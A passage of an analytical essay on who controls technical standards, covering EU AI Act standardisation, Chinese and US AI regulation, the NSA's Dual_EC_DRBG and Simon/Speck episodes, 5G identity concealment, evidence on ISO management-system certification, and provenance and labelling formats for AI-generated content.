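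Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission bypass the committee and write "common specifications" itself if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver inadequate work. Following these specifications also gives a presumption of conformity. Companies are under more pressure to follow them than to follow a standard, because a provider that doesn't must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. In February 2026 the Commission said it was not planning to use this power. It preferred to support JTC 21 and perhaps fill the gaps with guidance, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

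In October 2026 the Commission proposed to reform the whole system. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when the Commission may turn to common specifications and allow more use of specifications from outside the official European bodies. Companies could use interim documents to show conformity until a full standard is ready. The Commission expects the average development time for a standard to fall from six years to four. Standards bodies would have new duties on transparency and participation, and standards developed under EU law would be free to access.

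Stéphane Séjourné, a Commission vice-president, defended the reform by claiming that "those who set the standards shape the technologies, products and markets of tomorrow". The details of the proposal support a more cautious conclusion, because the Commission wants European standards bodies to have more influence worldwide but also wants to depend on them less. Parliament and the member states still have to approve the plan. Even at four years per standard, the system would be far too slow for AI models that developers replace every few months, unless the interim documents work well.

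### What the EU has delegated

JTC 21's experts have the most power over details that the law leaves open. If they decide that a set of robustness tests is sufficient, most providers will probably run only those tests. The Commission says it is not allowed to interfere in the technical content of a standard as long as the text meets the legal requirements. It can point out problems during drafting, but in the end it has to accept or reject the standard it receives.

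The Commission can reject a standard, as the case of ISO/IEC 42001 shows, but this power is hard to use. If it rejected the standard on accuracy in 2027, providers would have to meet the accuracy requirement without a standard or wait for another delay. The committee's experts know this, and it may help them get a mediocre text accepted.

After a standard is cited, Parliament or a member state can still object that it does not meet the law's requirements, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or remove the reference. Removing it would end the presumption of conformity without JTC 21's consent. The legislature can also amend the Act itself, as it did with the Omnibus, which took less than eight months from proposal to adoption.

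### National rules without an international standard

China can make a standard binding more directly. Its standardisation law separates recommended national standards from mandatory ones, which the government uses for purposes such as health, safety and national security. Companies may not make, sell or import products that fail to meet a mandatory standard. A mandatory standard on labelling AI-generated content has applied since September 2025. The WTO rule applies to mandatory standards for goods, but China can use the same exceptions as any other member.

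Recommended standards can have much the same effect if regulators rely on them. Before a company offers a chatbot to the Chinese public, it generally has to pass a security assessment and register the service. *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024), from China's cybersecurity standards committee, described how to carry out the assessment. A provider needed a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, including some on political content, and its chatbot had to give acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of a sample. China has since turned the document into a national standard. The standard is formally voluntary, but it has force because of the regulator that decides whether a chatbot may launch. Foreign developers who want to enter the market have to satisfy that regulator whatever SC 42 publishes.

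The US government went further in June 2026, without using a standard. An executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company could not restore until 1 July. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an analysis in the legal publication Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

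Anthropic probably lost more from nineteen days without its best models than it has so far from any clause in an international AI standard. The department could act because Anthropic is an American company and export law already gave the department wide powers. Neither depended on Americans holding the secretariat or chair of SC 42. Washington would have much less leverage over a Chinese developer that had already published its model for anyone to download.

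An order to withdraw a model can be quick, but it does not tell other developers how to avoid a similar order. They may become more careful about safety, or only about their relations with the government. To hold every developer to the same requirement, officials need a test that different laboratories can repeat and a result that counts as a pass. Most governments have too few specialists to write such tests alone, so they are likely to turn to outside experts, many of whom work for the companies the tests are meant to restrain.

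## Influence over security standards: encryption and 5G

The United States has already had this problem with encryption. In the early 2000s the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes encryption standards for federal agencies, relied heavily on experts from the National Security Agency (NSA). The NSA protects the US government's communications but also intercepts other people's, so it stood to gain from a standard that looked strong to everyone else but that only it could break.

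### The Dual_EC_DRBG generator

Encryption relies on secret keys, and computers make those keys with random-number generators. Anyone who can predict a generator's output can work out the keys, even if the rest of the encryption is sound. The NSA designed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG and promoted it in American and international standards bodies. It uses two published constants. Whoever chooses them can keep a secret number that lets them predict the output, which still looks random to everyone else. The NSA supplied the constants without publicly explaining how it had chosen them.

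ISO adopted the generator Dual_EC_DRBG in November 2005, according to Ashur and Luykx in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. The paper quotes the NSA's description of the effort as "a challenge in finesse". NIST published it in June 2006 as one of four recommended generators.

Cryptographers outside the committees soon found that the generator was far slower than the other three and that its output was slightly biased. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed in a short conference talk that the constants could conceal a back door. They did not accuse the NSA of having built one, and they had no way to find out whether it had. NIST kept the generator in its standard, which let companies create their own constants, but a product that used the generator could get US government certification only with the original ones.

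The security company RSA made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in its BSAFE software in 2004, before either body published it. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that included this choice. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products and said that after the 2007 warning it had relied on NIST's judgment. If the Reuters report is right, the NSA secured the default setting by paying for it, and RSA could then cite the standard as a respectable reason to keep it.

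Other companies included the generator mainly for certification. OpenSSL, a free encryption library used across the internet, added it to its certified version at a customer's request. A programming error stopped the generator from working at all in that version, and nobody reported the fault until late 2013. A list of certified products would therefore have greatly overstated how many people used the generator.

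In September 2013, newspapers reported that the NSA had deliberately written a weakness into the standard, citing documents leaked by former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Within days, NIST advised against using the generator, and it withdrew the generator in 2014. Companies could switch fairly easily because the same document included three other generators and the change needed only new software.

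The NSA had helped to spread a design with a back door that another attacker could take over. Juniper Networks, an American maker of network equipment, had used the generator in its firewalls with a constant of its own. In 2015 Juniper disclosed that someone had tampered with the software, and researchers found that the intruder had replaced that constant.

### Simon and Speck

The NSA published two new ciphers, Simon and Speck, in the summer of 2013, just as the Snowden disclosures began. Both were designed for small devices with little memory or power. In autumn 2014, the US national body proposed adding them to ISO/IEC 29192-2, a general standard for such "lightweight" encryption. The NSA says it wanted them standardized so that the Defense Department could buy secure equipment on the commercial market.

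The proposal went to the cryptography working group of SC 27, the joint ISO and IEC committee for information security. Two of the ciphers' designers became the project's editors. When the group first asked for views, Russia and the United States supported the proposal, while Norway and Germany opposed it. Many experts wanted the NSA to explain its design choices and say which attacks it had tried, as cipher designers normally do. At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, participants also raised Dual_EC_DRBG. By their account, an NSA expert replied that the agency had apologised and it was time to move on.

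As concessions, the editors removed the smaller versions of the ciphers, which critics considered insecure, and in 2017 published a design rationale that relied largely on research by outsiders. The designers claimed a safety margin averaging around 30 percent, but critics using the document's own figures calculated less than 20 percent for every version of Speck. The editors said the critics had misunderstood, and refused to tell the group whether the NSA had known in 2013 about the attacks that academics published later, or whether it knew of others.

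The project needed about two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions. In the first ballot, 15 countries voted in favour, 8 voted against and 26 abstained, leaving it one vote short. It reached the threshold in the second ballot, by 15 to 7, but the group decided that serious objections remained and held a third, in which it fell short at 14 to 8. In April 2018, at a meeting of 16 countries in Wuhan, eight voted to cancel the project, four wanted another ballot and four abstained. SC 27 later confirmed the cancellation.

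Dual_EC_DRBG probably cost the NSA this standard, because the votes were so close that distrust in one or two countries could have changed the result. But any designer who withheld information would have met opposition, and the working group said that its decision was not a judgment on the ciphers' security. The NSA attests that it knows of no technique that would let it or anyone else exploit them. An agency with a clean record might have persuaded a few more countries with that assurance, although they had no way to check it. (Ashur and Luykx took part in the discussions as critics of the proposal, and the fullest accounts of the dispute come from them.)

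The NSA had more success with another committee. In November 2018, seven months after the vote in Wuhan, ISO published that committee's standards for using Simon and Speck in radio tags, the small chips that identify goods in warehouses and shops (NSA's *SIMON and SPECK New Publication Update* describes both). The ciphers suit devices that can't run heavier encryption. The NSA had influenced these standards, but tag makers didn't have to use its ciphers because the series already offered several alternatives.

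### How 5G conceals a subscriber's identity

The proposer of Simon and Speck could not get its text approved. Privacy in 5G shows what can happen after a standards body approves a good text.

Every SIM card holds a permanent number that identifies the subscriber. A 4G phone will send this number unencrypted if a network requests it before the two have authenticated each other. Devices called IMSI catchers exploit this by posing as base stations. Police forces and criminals use them to find out which subscribers are nearby and follow their movements.

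*Protecting Subscriber Identifiers with Subscription Concealed Identifier (SUCI)* (Bartock, Cichonski and colleagues, 2026) explains 5G's remedy. The operator stores a public key on the SIM card. The phone or the SIM combines it with a new temporary key and encrypts the part of the subscriber identifier that is unique to the individual. Only the subscriber's own operator has the private key to decrypt it. The encrypted version is different each time, so an eavesdropper can't link one to another. The codes for the country and operator stay readable because other networks need them to route the request. The protection still works abroad, but these codes may make a lone foreign visitor stand out.

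3GPP included concealment of the subscriber's permanent identity number in the first version of 5G but did not require operators to turn it on. *Measuring the Deployment of 5G Security Enhancement* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes between features that are mandatory to support, which manufacturers must build into their equipment, and features that are also mandatory to use, which operators must switch on. Protection against tampering with control messages is mandatory to support and to use, but concealment is mandatory only to support. An operator may choose a "null scheme", in which the phone sends the number in the new format without encrypting it, and the network still complies with the standard.

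An operator that wants to use concealment needs a "standalone" network, meaning one with a 5G core, the central system that authenticates subscribers. Many early 5G networks connected 5G radio equipment to a 4G core, where concealment doesn't work. The SIM card also has to hold the operator's key. In *Bye Bye IMSI Catchers*, a 2018 conference talk, Huang said operators could leave concealment off because they might not be able to make all their customers replace their 4G cards.

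### What researchers found in live networks

In Beijing, Nie and colleagues tested the networks of three Chinese operators that together served hundreds of millions of 5G subscribers. *European 5G Security in the Wild* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2023) tested two operators in six Spanish cities. *Demystifying Privacy in 5G Stand Alone Networks* (Eleftherakis, Otim and colleagues, 2024) examined private networks that a large operator ran in one Spanish city. The most recent tests, in *5G-Shark* (Lasierra, Garcia-Aviles and colleagues, 2026), used seven devices with three commercial operators.

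| Study | Networks tested | Networks that concealed the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | China: 3 operators, standalone | 0 of 3 |
| Lasierra and colleagues, 2023 | Spain: 2 operators, 4G core | 0 of 2 |
| Eleftherakis and colleagues, 2024 | Spain: 3 private networks of one operator, standalone | 3 of 3 |
| Eleftherakis and colleagues, 2024 | Spain: 1 private network of the same operator, 4G core | 0 of 1 |
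| Lasierra and colleagues, 2026 | 2 operators, standalone | 2 of 2, except with one old SIM card |
| Lasierra and colleagues, 2026 | 3 operators, 4G core | 0 of 3 |

No network with a 4G core concealed the identity. The share of standalone networks that did rose from none of three in 2022 to all five in the two later studies. This suggests progress, but the samples are small and come from different places. Concealment is also easier for private networks, since their operators have few SIM cards to issue. A 5G core is not enough by itself, because all three Chinese operators had one and still used the null scheme.

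The 2026 tests also show that few people may benefit even when an operator does everything right. Only three of the seven devices could connect to the commercial standalone networks. The others did not get concealment, mostly because they did not support the networks' frequencies. The exception was a phone with an old SIM card, which sent its number unencrypted on a network that protected newer cards.

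*Fact-Checking 5G Security* (Lasierra, Ludant and colleagues, 2025) compared networks in Spain, Germany, France, Canada and the United States. Compliance with 5G security standards was nearly complete in the North American networks studied, but lower in Europe and in the earlier Chinese results. In 2021 an advisory group to the US telecoms regulator recommended that American operators use concealment. The recommendation may have helped, but it was not binding, and differences in how soon operators built standalone networks could also explain the gap.

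Nie and colleagues urged 3GPP to make the use of concealment mandatory. Operators that left it off could then no longer claim to comply with the standard, but the study's own results give reason to doubt that this would be enough. After a phone connects, the network gives it a temporary identity to use in place of the permanent one. The standard requires operators to replace this temporary identity at certain times, such as after the phone responds to an alert about an incoming message. None of the three Chinese operators replaced it after such alerts. In Spain, Eleftherakis and colleagues found that one of the three standalone networks broke the same rule and kept an identity unchanged for two days, although all three had switched on concealment, which was optional.

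Operators can also undermine concealment by assigning predictable temporary identities. In their 2026 tests, Lasierra and colleagues found that one operator hid the permanent number correctly on its standalone network but issued temporary identities almost in sequence. An observer could link 96 percent of consecutive identities to the same subscriber. For another operator, which had only a 4G core in the test area, the share was 7 percent because it assigned identities more randomly. Its customers were harder to track by this method, but it did not conceal their permanent numbers at all.

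### The IETF and mass surveillance

The Snowden disclosures had a different effect on the IETF, the internet standards body. In May 2014 it published RFC 7258, which records its members' agreement that mass surveillance, whether by governments or companies, is a technical attack that protocol designers should counter where possible. The document applies to the IETF's own design work and gives it no power over websites or network operators.

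Encryption then spread quickly on the web. Around 40 percent of the pages that Firefox users loaded came over encrypted connections at the end of 2015, and about 80 percent did by early 2020. RFC 7258 was not the only cause, since large companies such as Google had started to encrypt their services earlier and the disclosures gave them a strong reason to do more. But the IETF's members had agreed on a goal, and many of them worked for companies that could act on it.

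Browser makers did much of the enforcement. In 2015 the IETF published HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol for loading web pages. Members could not agree to make encryption compulsory, so the standard left it optional. The main browsers then supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, so websites had to encrypt their traffic to get the extra speed. From 2018 Google's Chrome browser also labelled every unencrypted page "Not secure". Encryption was optional in HTTP/2, as concealment was in 5G, but website owners who did not encrypt now risked losing visitors.

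### Who could check, and who paid

A web browser can automatically detect whether a connection is encrypted and warn the user if it isn't. The cost of encryption to website owners also fell sharply after late 2015, when the non-profit service Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates, the digital documents that websites need for encrypted connections. Donors and sponsors, including browser makers, paid for the service.

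A 5G subscriber usually can't see whether an operator conceals the permanent number. Researchers can find out, but they need special software or radio equipment. The operator pays for the new core and SIM cards, and is unlikely to win customers with a protection they can't see. Lasierra and colleagues suggest that phones should warn users when a network asks for an unencrypted identity. The warning would be similar to the browser's, although it would be harder for subscribers to change operators than to leave a website.

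Checking compliance made matters worse with Dual_EC_DRBG, because a product had to use the NSA's constants to pass a laboratory's tests. Only the agency could know whether it had kept the secret number. Customers were unaware of the risk, though they would be the ones harmed if someone read their messages. Once they lost confidence in the generator, replacing it cost little, so the NSA's control over those products did not last.

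Safety procedures at AI companies are more like 5G concealment than web encryption, because the developer pays for them and customers can't tell whether the company assessed a chatbot's risks before releasing it. Someone else has to check, and under a management-system standard that is usually an auditor the company hires.

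## Whether certification changes what companies do

A company seeking an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate first decides what it will cover, which may be the whole business or a single product. IBM got one for the management system behind its Granite language models. Amazon's cloud business got one in November 2024 for four named services, according to Bright Defense's *ISO 42001 Moves From AI Standard To Vendor Requirement*. Customers therefore have to check whether a supplier's certificate covers the product on offer.

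### From scope to certificate

The company then draws up the policies and risk assessments that the standard requires. An annex to the standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where data came from and giving people a way to report harm. The company writes a statement of applicability, which says which controls it uses and justifies leaving out the rest. It must also audit itself and have its managers review the results.

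An outside auditor first reads the company's documents to see whether it is ready for the main audit. In that audit, the auditor interviews staff and samples records to check whether staff follow the written procedures. The company must correct any serious failure before it gets the certificate, which lasts three years. The auditor returns at least once a year for a shorter surveillance visit, and may make an extra visit after a serious incident or a change of scope.

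Companies hire their own certifiers, so a certifier that is too strict may lose customers. Accreditation bodies supervise certifiers to limit this problem. For example, the ANSI National Accreditation Board accredits Schellman, the firm Oracle used. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for firms that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI. This should make certificates from different firms more comparable. *AI Governance and ISO 42001 FAQs* (Manimbo and Sigman, 2026), an article from Schellman, reports that interest in certification has surged.

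### What the auditor does not test

Suppose a developer's procedures require it to test whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor can ask for the test record and for documents showing who approved the release and why. But the auditor does not have to repeat the test or query the model, and the standard does not specify what result should stop a release. A developer with no such test could probably still pass if its risk assessment included a plausible reason for not having one. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* states that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls".

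Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that a model may respond to an unfamiliar prompt in ways nobody considered at certification. A developer may also release several new models between annual visits.

Certifiers limit what they promise. EY CertifyPoint's *Certificate* (2025) for Google's quality management system, issued under a different standard of the same type, states that auditors examine only samples and disclaims "any form of assurance on the performance of the organization being certified".

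### Which AI developers hold the certificate

Anthropic announced its certification in January 2025. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025) confirms the certificate but does not give its scope. Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft has extended its certification to Microsoft 365 Copilot, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*.

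It is unclear whether OpenAI has an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026), a table dated 28 July, shows which of its products have passed audits for security and privacy standards, but it has no column for ISO/IEC 42001. Yet in June, StackPosture's *OpenAI*, a page on a site that tracks such certificates, listed ISO/IEC 42001 among the certificates on OpenAI's trust portal.

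### How certified companies can look safer

No good study has measured whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI safer. Researchers have studied older management-system standards for workplace safety and the environment, which work in much the same way. The main difficulty in measuring the effect of certification is that companies choose whether to certify. If careful companies choose it more often, certified companies will have better records even if certification changes nothing.

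An invented example shows how large this selection effect can be. Of 200 factories of equal size, 100 are careful and have two accidents a year each, and the other 100 are careless and have six each. Certification costs the careful factories little because they already keep good records, so 40 of them certify, but only ten of the careless ones do.

| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful factories (2 accidents each) | 40 | 60 |
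| Careless factories (6 accidents each) | 10 | 90 |
| Total accidents | 140 | 660 |
| Average per factory | 2.8 | 4.4 |

Certified factories have 36 percent fewer accidents, although certification has not prevented any. Suppose every factory installs better machine guards the following year and accidents halve everywhere. A certified factory could truthfully advertise that its accidents fell by half after it was certified.

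A researcher can avoid both mistakes by matching each certified factory with an uncertified one that had a similar record, then comparing how much each improved. In this example, careful factories go from two accidents to one with or without a certificate, so the estimated effect is zero.

### Workplace injuries

The best evidence that certification can work comes from *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024). The study examined OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard that later became the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 set requirements for procedures, not results. The study combined certifiers' records from 1995 to 2016 with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. *Prioritizing people*, a report by BSI, which sells certification, puts the number of certified workplaces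 at roughly 300.

Workplaces that chose certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. To remove this difference, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with others that had been about as likely to certify, and compared the changes in both groups. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 percent.

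The method can't rule out every other explanation. If a company hired a better safety manager in the same year it applied for the certificate, the study's estimate of the certificate's effect might include the manager's. The injury data also come from employers' own reports, and certification may change how well employers record injuries. Still, a reduction this large is a good reason not to dismiss management standards as paperwork.

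Evidence from Spain is weaker and less encouraging. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 companies, 1,898 of them certified. Certified companies had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and the others had 62, but this difference was not statistically significant. After the researchers allowed for industry and company size, certification was associated with slightly fewer minor accidents. They had data from only one survey, so they couldn't check whether the certified companies had improved.

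The Spanish study also found that certificates were more common in dangerous industries. About 45 percent of construction companies had one, compared with 29 percent of organisations in public administration and education. This is consistent with the American finding that safer workplaces certify, because builders may want a certificate to show customers that they take safety seriously, and the safest builders may find it easiest to get one. Comparing certified and uncertified companies without accounting for industry could therefore make certification look useless or even harmful.

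Fatal accidents were more common in certified companies, at 0.59 per 1,000 employees against 0.05. But deaths were very rare, and the study averaged the companies' rates without giving larger companies more weight. Two deaths, each in a certified company with two employees, would be enough to produce almost the whole gap.

### Pollution

ISO 14001, published in 1996, is the equivalent standard for environmental management. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), by Potoski and Prakash, examined 3,709 American facilities regulated under the Clean Air Act, 151 of which had been certified by the end of 2001. It measured how much of 2000 and 2001 each facility spent out of compliance with air-pollution rules.

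They first estimated how likely each facility was to certify, using its size, past compliance, emissions, inspections and other characteristics. They then estimated the effect of certification on compliance, allowing for unmeasured differences between facilities that might influence both. Certification appeared to reduce the time facilities spent out of compliance by about 25 days a year.

Much of that result comes from the statistical adjustment. Certified facilities were out of compliance 11.4 percent of the time and uncertified ones 12.5 percent, a difference of only about four days a year. The adjusted effect is larger because, under the model, facilities with hidden compliance problems were more likely to certify. That is plausible, since facilities with middling records were more likely to join than those that always or never complied. But readers who doubt the model have much less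 reason to accept the 25-day figure.

Blackman (2011), in *Does Eco-Certification Boost Regulatory Compliance in Developing Countries?*, found no evidence that certification improved compliance in Mexico. The study covered more than 80,000 plants, 298 of them certified. Plants that the environmental regulator had recently fined were more likely to certify. Blackman matched certified plants with similar uncertified ones and found that the regulator later fined both groups equally often. Fines only reflect violations that inspectors catch, so the study could have missed a small improvement.

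*The impact of ISO 14001 on corporate environmental performance*, a Swedish study, followed 116 firms over 12 years, 66 with an environmental management system and 50 without. It accounted for improvements firms had made before adopting the system, and found no significant difference in the rate of improvement in any of six areas. With so few firms, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

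Potoski and Prakash later studied whole countries in *Do Voluntary Programs Reduce Pollution?* (2013). Across 138 countries, a 1 percent increase in ISO 14001 adoption was associated with a fall of about 0.064 percent in sulphur dioxide emissions. They found no significant link with water pollution in data from 72 countries. They had expected a weaker result for water because regulators and campaigners pay more attention to pollution they can see. National totals cannot show whether the certified factories were the ones that cut their emissions, but the explanation based on visibility makes sense, and mobile operators had a similar reason to leave 5G concealment off.

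### Certificates without practice

These averages may hide large differences between certified companies. Aravind and Christmann (2011) compared ISO 14001 facilities by how thoroughly they implemented the standard. Facilities that implemented it well performed better environmentally than uncertified ones, but those that had spent little time or money maintaining their systems did not, as Ferron Vilchez (2016) explains.

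The study shows that a certificate alone is a poor guide to a company's conduct. It is less clear that good implementation caused the better results, because managers who take a standard seriously might have reduced pollution without it. To separate these explanations, a researcher would need to know how each facility performed before adopting the standard, or find companies that had to implement it properly for an unrelated reason.

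Auditors are supposed to catch companies that get certified and then ignore their own procedures. Regulators and managers told Potoski and Prakash that outside audits did help to prevent this. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues describe such audits as often ambiguous and unreliable. Both accounts could be right about different auditors, which is why rules for certifiers, such as ISO/IEC 42006, matter.

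A company may also benefit from a management system without paying to have it certified. Blackman describes an American study by King and colleagues in which companies that adopted an environmental management system reduced their toxic emissions, but certifying the system brought no further reduction. Certification might also add little to the safety of an AI developer that already has good internal procedures, though without it customers would find it harder to know that those procedures existed.

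### How far the results apply to AI

The 20 percent fall in workplace injuries is most relevant to companies that use AI for routine tasks, such as sorting job applications or answering customers' questions. Their systems make frequent mistakes that staff can record and correct, and a standard that makes someone responsible for this could plausibly help. Many companies use AI this way, so researchers could also compare those with and without certificates.

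Studying catastrophic risks from the most advanced models this way would be nearly impossible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten leading developers have one serious incident a year each, and that certification reduces incidents by 20 percent at the five that adopt it. The certified group would have four incidents a year and the other group five. Even if the incidents were independent and the two groups were otherwise identical, a researcher would need about 70 years of data for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. But the developers differ in many ways, and their models would change completely in that time.

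Incident records would also be much worse than the data on injuries and air pollution. American employers have to record work injuries under common rules, and government inspectors decide whether a factory complies with clean-air law. There is no equally complete public record of the harm AI models cause. Users may never report a dangerous answer, and a developer that monitors its models closely will find more incidents than one that doesn't. If certification led a developer to monitor more closely, its record could look worse even as its models became safer.

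The older standards also operated alongside legal requirements. Potoski and Prakash said they were not claiming that ISO 14001 could replace mandatory rules or would still work if those rules were weaker. An American factory that ignored its environmental procedures risked a penalty from the regulator, whatever its certifier concluded. An AI developer's management system lacks this support where the law sets no requirements for how its models behave. Workplace accidents also cost the employer money directly, while much of the harm from an unsafe model may fall on people who have never dealt with the developer.

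Researchers could learn more from what developers do than from rare disasters. Because companies choose the scope of their certificates, researchers may be able to compare certified and uncertified products within the same company. If engineers began to fix reported faults faster in the certified products after the first audit, but not in similar uncertified ones, that would be good evidence that the standard had changed how they worked. For advanced models, researchers could check whether developers completed the safety tests in their own procedures before each release, and whether a bad result ever delayed a release. Companies that follow the standard have the necessary records, but auditors normally have to keep them confidential.

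## Standards for marking AI-generated content

Standards for marking AI-generated content are a good case for studying who gains control when a standard spreads. Several already compete, and some have legal force. Outsiders can also test the results by uploading an AI-generated video to a social network and checking whether viewers are told that it is AI-generated, whereas they usually can't see whether a developer followed its own safety procedures.

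The law firm DLA Piper (2026) distinguishes marking, which puts a machine-detectable signal into the file, from disclosure, which is a visible notice telling people that AI made the content. Viewers of a properly marked video may therefore still not know that AI made it.

### How Content Credentials work

The best-known format for marking AI-generated content is Content Credentials. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, began developing it in 2021, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) now maintains it. The format records a file's provenance (where the content came from and whether AI made or changed it). A generator such as OpenAI's Sora creates this record in five steps when it makes a video.

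1. The generator writes short statements about the video, called assertions. One might say that AI created it, and another might name the tool.
2. It calculates a hash of the video, a short string of characters that depends on every byte of the file. Changing even one byte produces a different hash.
3. It puts the hashes of the video and of the assertions into a "claim" and signs the claim with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only the holder of the secret key can produce it.
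4. It adds a certificate that shows whose key it is, and often a time stamp from a trusted service. The time stamp lets people check the signature even after the certificate has expired.
5. It stores all of this in the file as a "manifest". Editing software that supports the format can later add a manifest of its own, so the file builds up a history.

A program that reads the file recalculates the hashes, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification bases decisions about trust on the signer's identity.

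An intact manifest proves that a particular company made certain statements about this exact file, but not that those statements are true or complete. If someone displays an AI-generated picture on a screen and photographs it with a camera that signs its images, the manifest will correctly describe the result as a photograph. A missing manifest proves even less, because most genuine photographs don't have one.

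Manifests are also easy to lose, even when nobody intends to deceive. A screenshot copies the picture but not its manifest, and a platform that compresses a video may write a new file without one. Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* notes that copying, reformatting or re-uploading a file can remove its metadata, the descriptive information stored with the content.

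### Invisible watermarks

A watermark is part of the content. The generator slightly alters the pixels or sound in a pattern that a detector can recognise but people don't notice. In text, the generator can use some words slightly more often than it otherwise would, which a detector can pick up only in a long enough passage. Because the pattern runs through the whole work, it can survive compression and resizing that would destroy a manifest. Heavy editing or a deliberate attack may remove it, and detectors can make mistakes because they test for a statistical pattern, not an exact match.

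A watermark usually shows that a particular company's tool made or changed the content, but gives little or no history of edits. Only people with the detector can use it. *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (The Washington Post, 2025) reported that in October 2025 neither OpenAI nor Google let the public use its detector. Google has since started to spread its own technology, SynthID, more widely. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI as partners.

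The two methods can work together. A program can use a watermark, or a "fingerprint" calculated from how the picture looks, to find a copy of a lost manifest in an online store. ImgKey's *C2PA overview* describes this combination as the basis of "durable" Content Credentials. The combination helps only if somebody maintains the store and the viewer's software searches it.

### Who controls the formats

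C2PA is an industry consortium, so national standards bodies have no vote in it. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI sit on its steering committee, and TikTok is an ordinary member. Some of these companies make AI generators, own platforms where people see the generated content, and help write the format that carries provenance data from generator to platform.

Its trust lists give C2PA another kind of power. C2PA (2025) maintains one list for signers and another for time-stamp services, and runs a programme that checks whether products conform. A developer who is not on the signer list can still produce a mathematically correct signature, but programs that rely on the list will treat the signer as unknown. C2PA needs some way to keep out careless or dishonest signers, but a small developer might reasonably worry that its largest competitors help decide how it can qualify.

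C2PA's format is also going through ISO's standards process, as ISO 22144. ASIS&T's *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information* explains that the draft is on a fast track and goes straight to publication if the vote is positive. ISO's *Authenticity of Information* showed the draft open for comment and voting in January 2025, but in July 2026 *Authenticity of information*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still listed only that draft.

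JPEG Trust, a framework for recording the origin and integrity of media, has got further. It was written by the joint ISO and IEC committee responsible for JPEG images. The first part appeared in 2025, and a second edition had reached its final text by February 2026, according to ISS's *ISO/IEC PRF 21617-1* (2026), a Serbian catalogue entry. ISO's draft includes an annex on how JPEG Trust relates to Content Credentials, so the two probably complement each other more than they compete.

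The ITU convenes the AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration to coordinate this work. World Standards Cooperation, which leads the group on behalf of the IEC, ISO and ITU, lists C2PA, the human rights organisation Witness and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology among the participants. In July 2025 the group published a technical paper and a policy paper (Digital Forensics Magazine, *AI and Multimedia Authenticity Standards Collaboration launches two papers*, 2025). The group looks for gaps between standards and encourages others to fill them, but it cannot require anyone to use the results.

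SC 42 wrote none of these formats, so a country could have filled every post in SC 42 and still had no say over how a photograph records its origin.

### China's labelling rules

Without waiting for an international standard, China's internet regulator and other ministries issued labelling measures in March 2025, together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. Both took effect on 1 September 2025, according to Inside Privacy's *China releases new labeling requirements for AI-generated content* (2025).

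The standard is specific about visible labels. An image label must include "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and a word for generation or synthesis. It must be at the edge or in a corner, and the height of its text must be at least 5 percent of the length of the image's shortest side, so an image 1,080 pixels wide and 1,920 high needs letters at least 54 pixels high. A video label must appear at the start and last at least two seconds. Audio can carry a spoken notice or a short-long-short-short rhythm, which is Morse code for "AI".

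The metadata also contains a hidden label, a text field named "AIGC" according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*. The value 1 means AI generated the content, 2 that it may have, and 3 that someone suspects it did. The field also names the company that produced the content and gives the item a unique number, with matching entries for the platform that distributes it. Watermarks are optional, as is a code that would reveal tampering, so anyone with a metadata editor could delete or forge a basic label.

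The Chinese rules partly make up for this weakness by banning malicious removal and forgery and by placing duties on platforms. *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), available in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires a platform to check each file for the hidden label and, if it finds one, to tell viewers that AI made the content. If there is no label, the platform must describe the content as possibly AI-generated when the user says that AI was involved, or as suspected when the user says nothing but the platform detects signs of AI. The platform therefore remains responsible even when a label is lost, which it would not in a system that depended only on manifests.

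One large exception allows a service to give a user a file without a visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it and the service keeps a log for at least six months.

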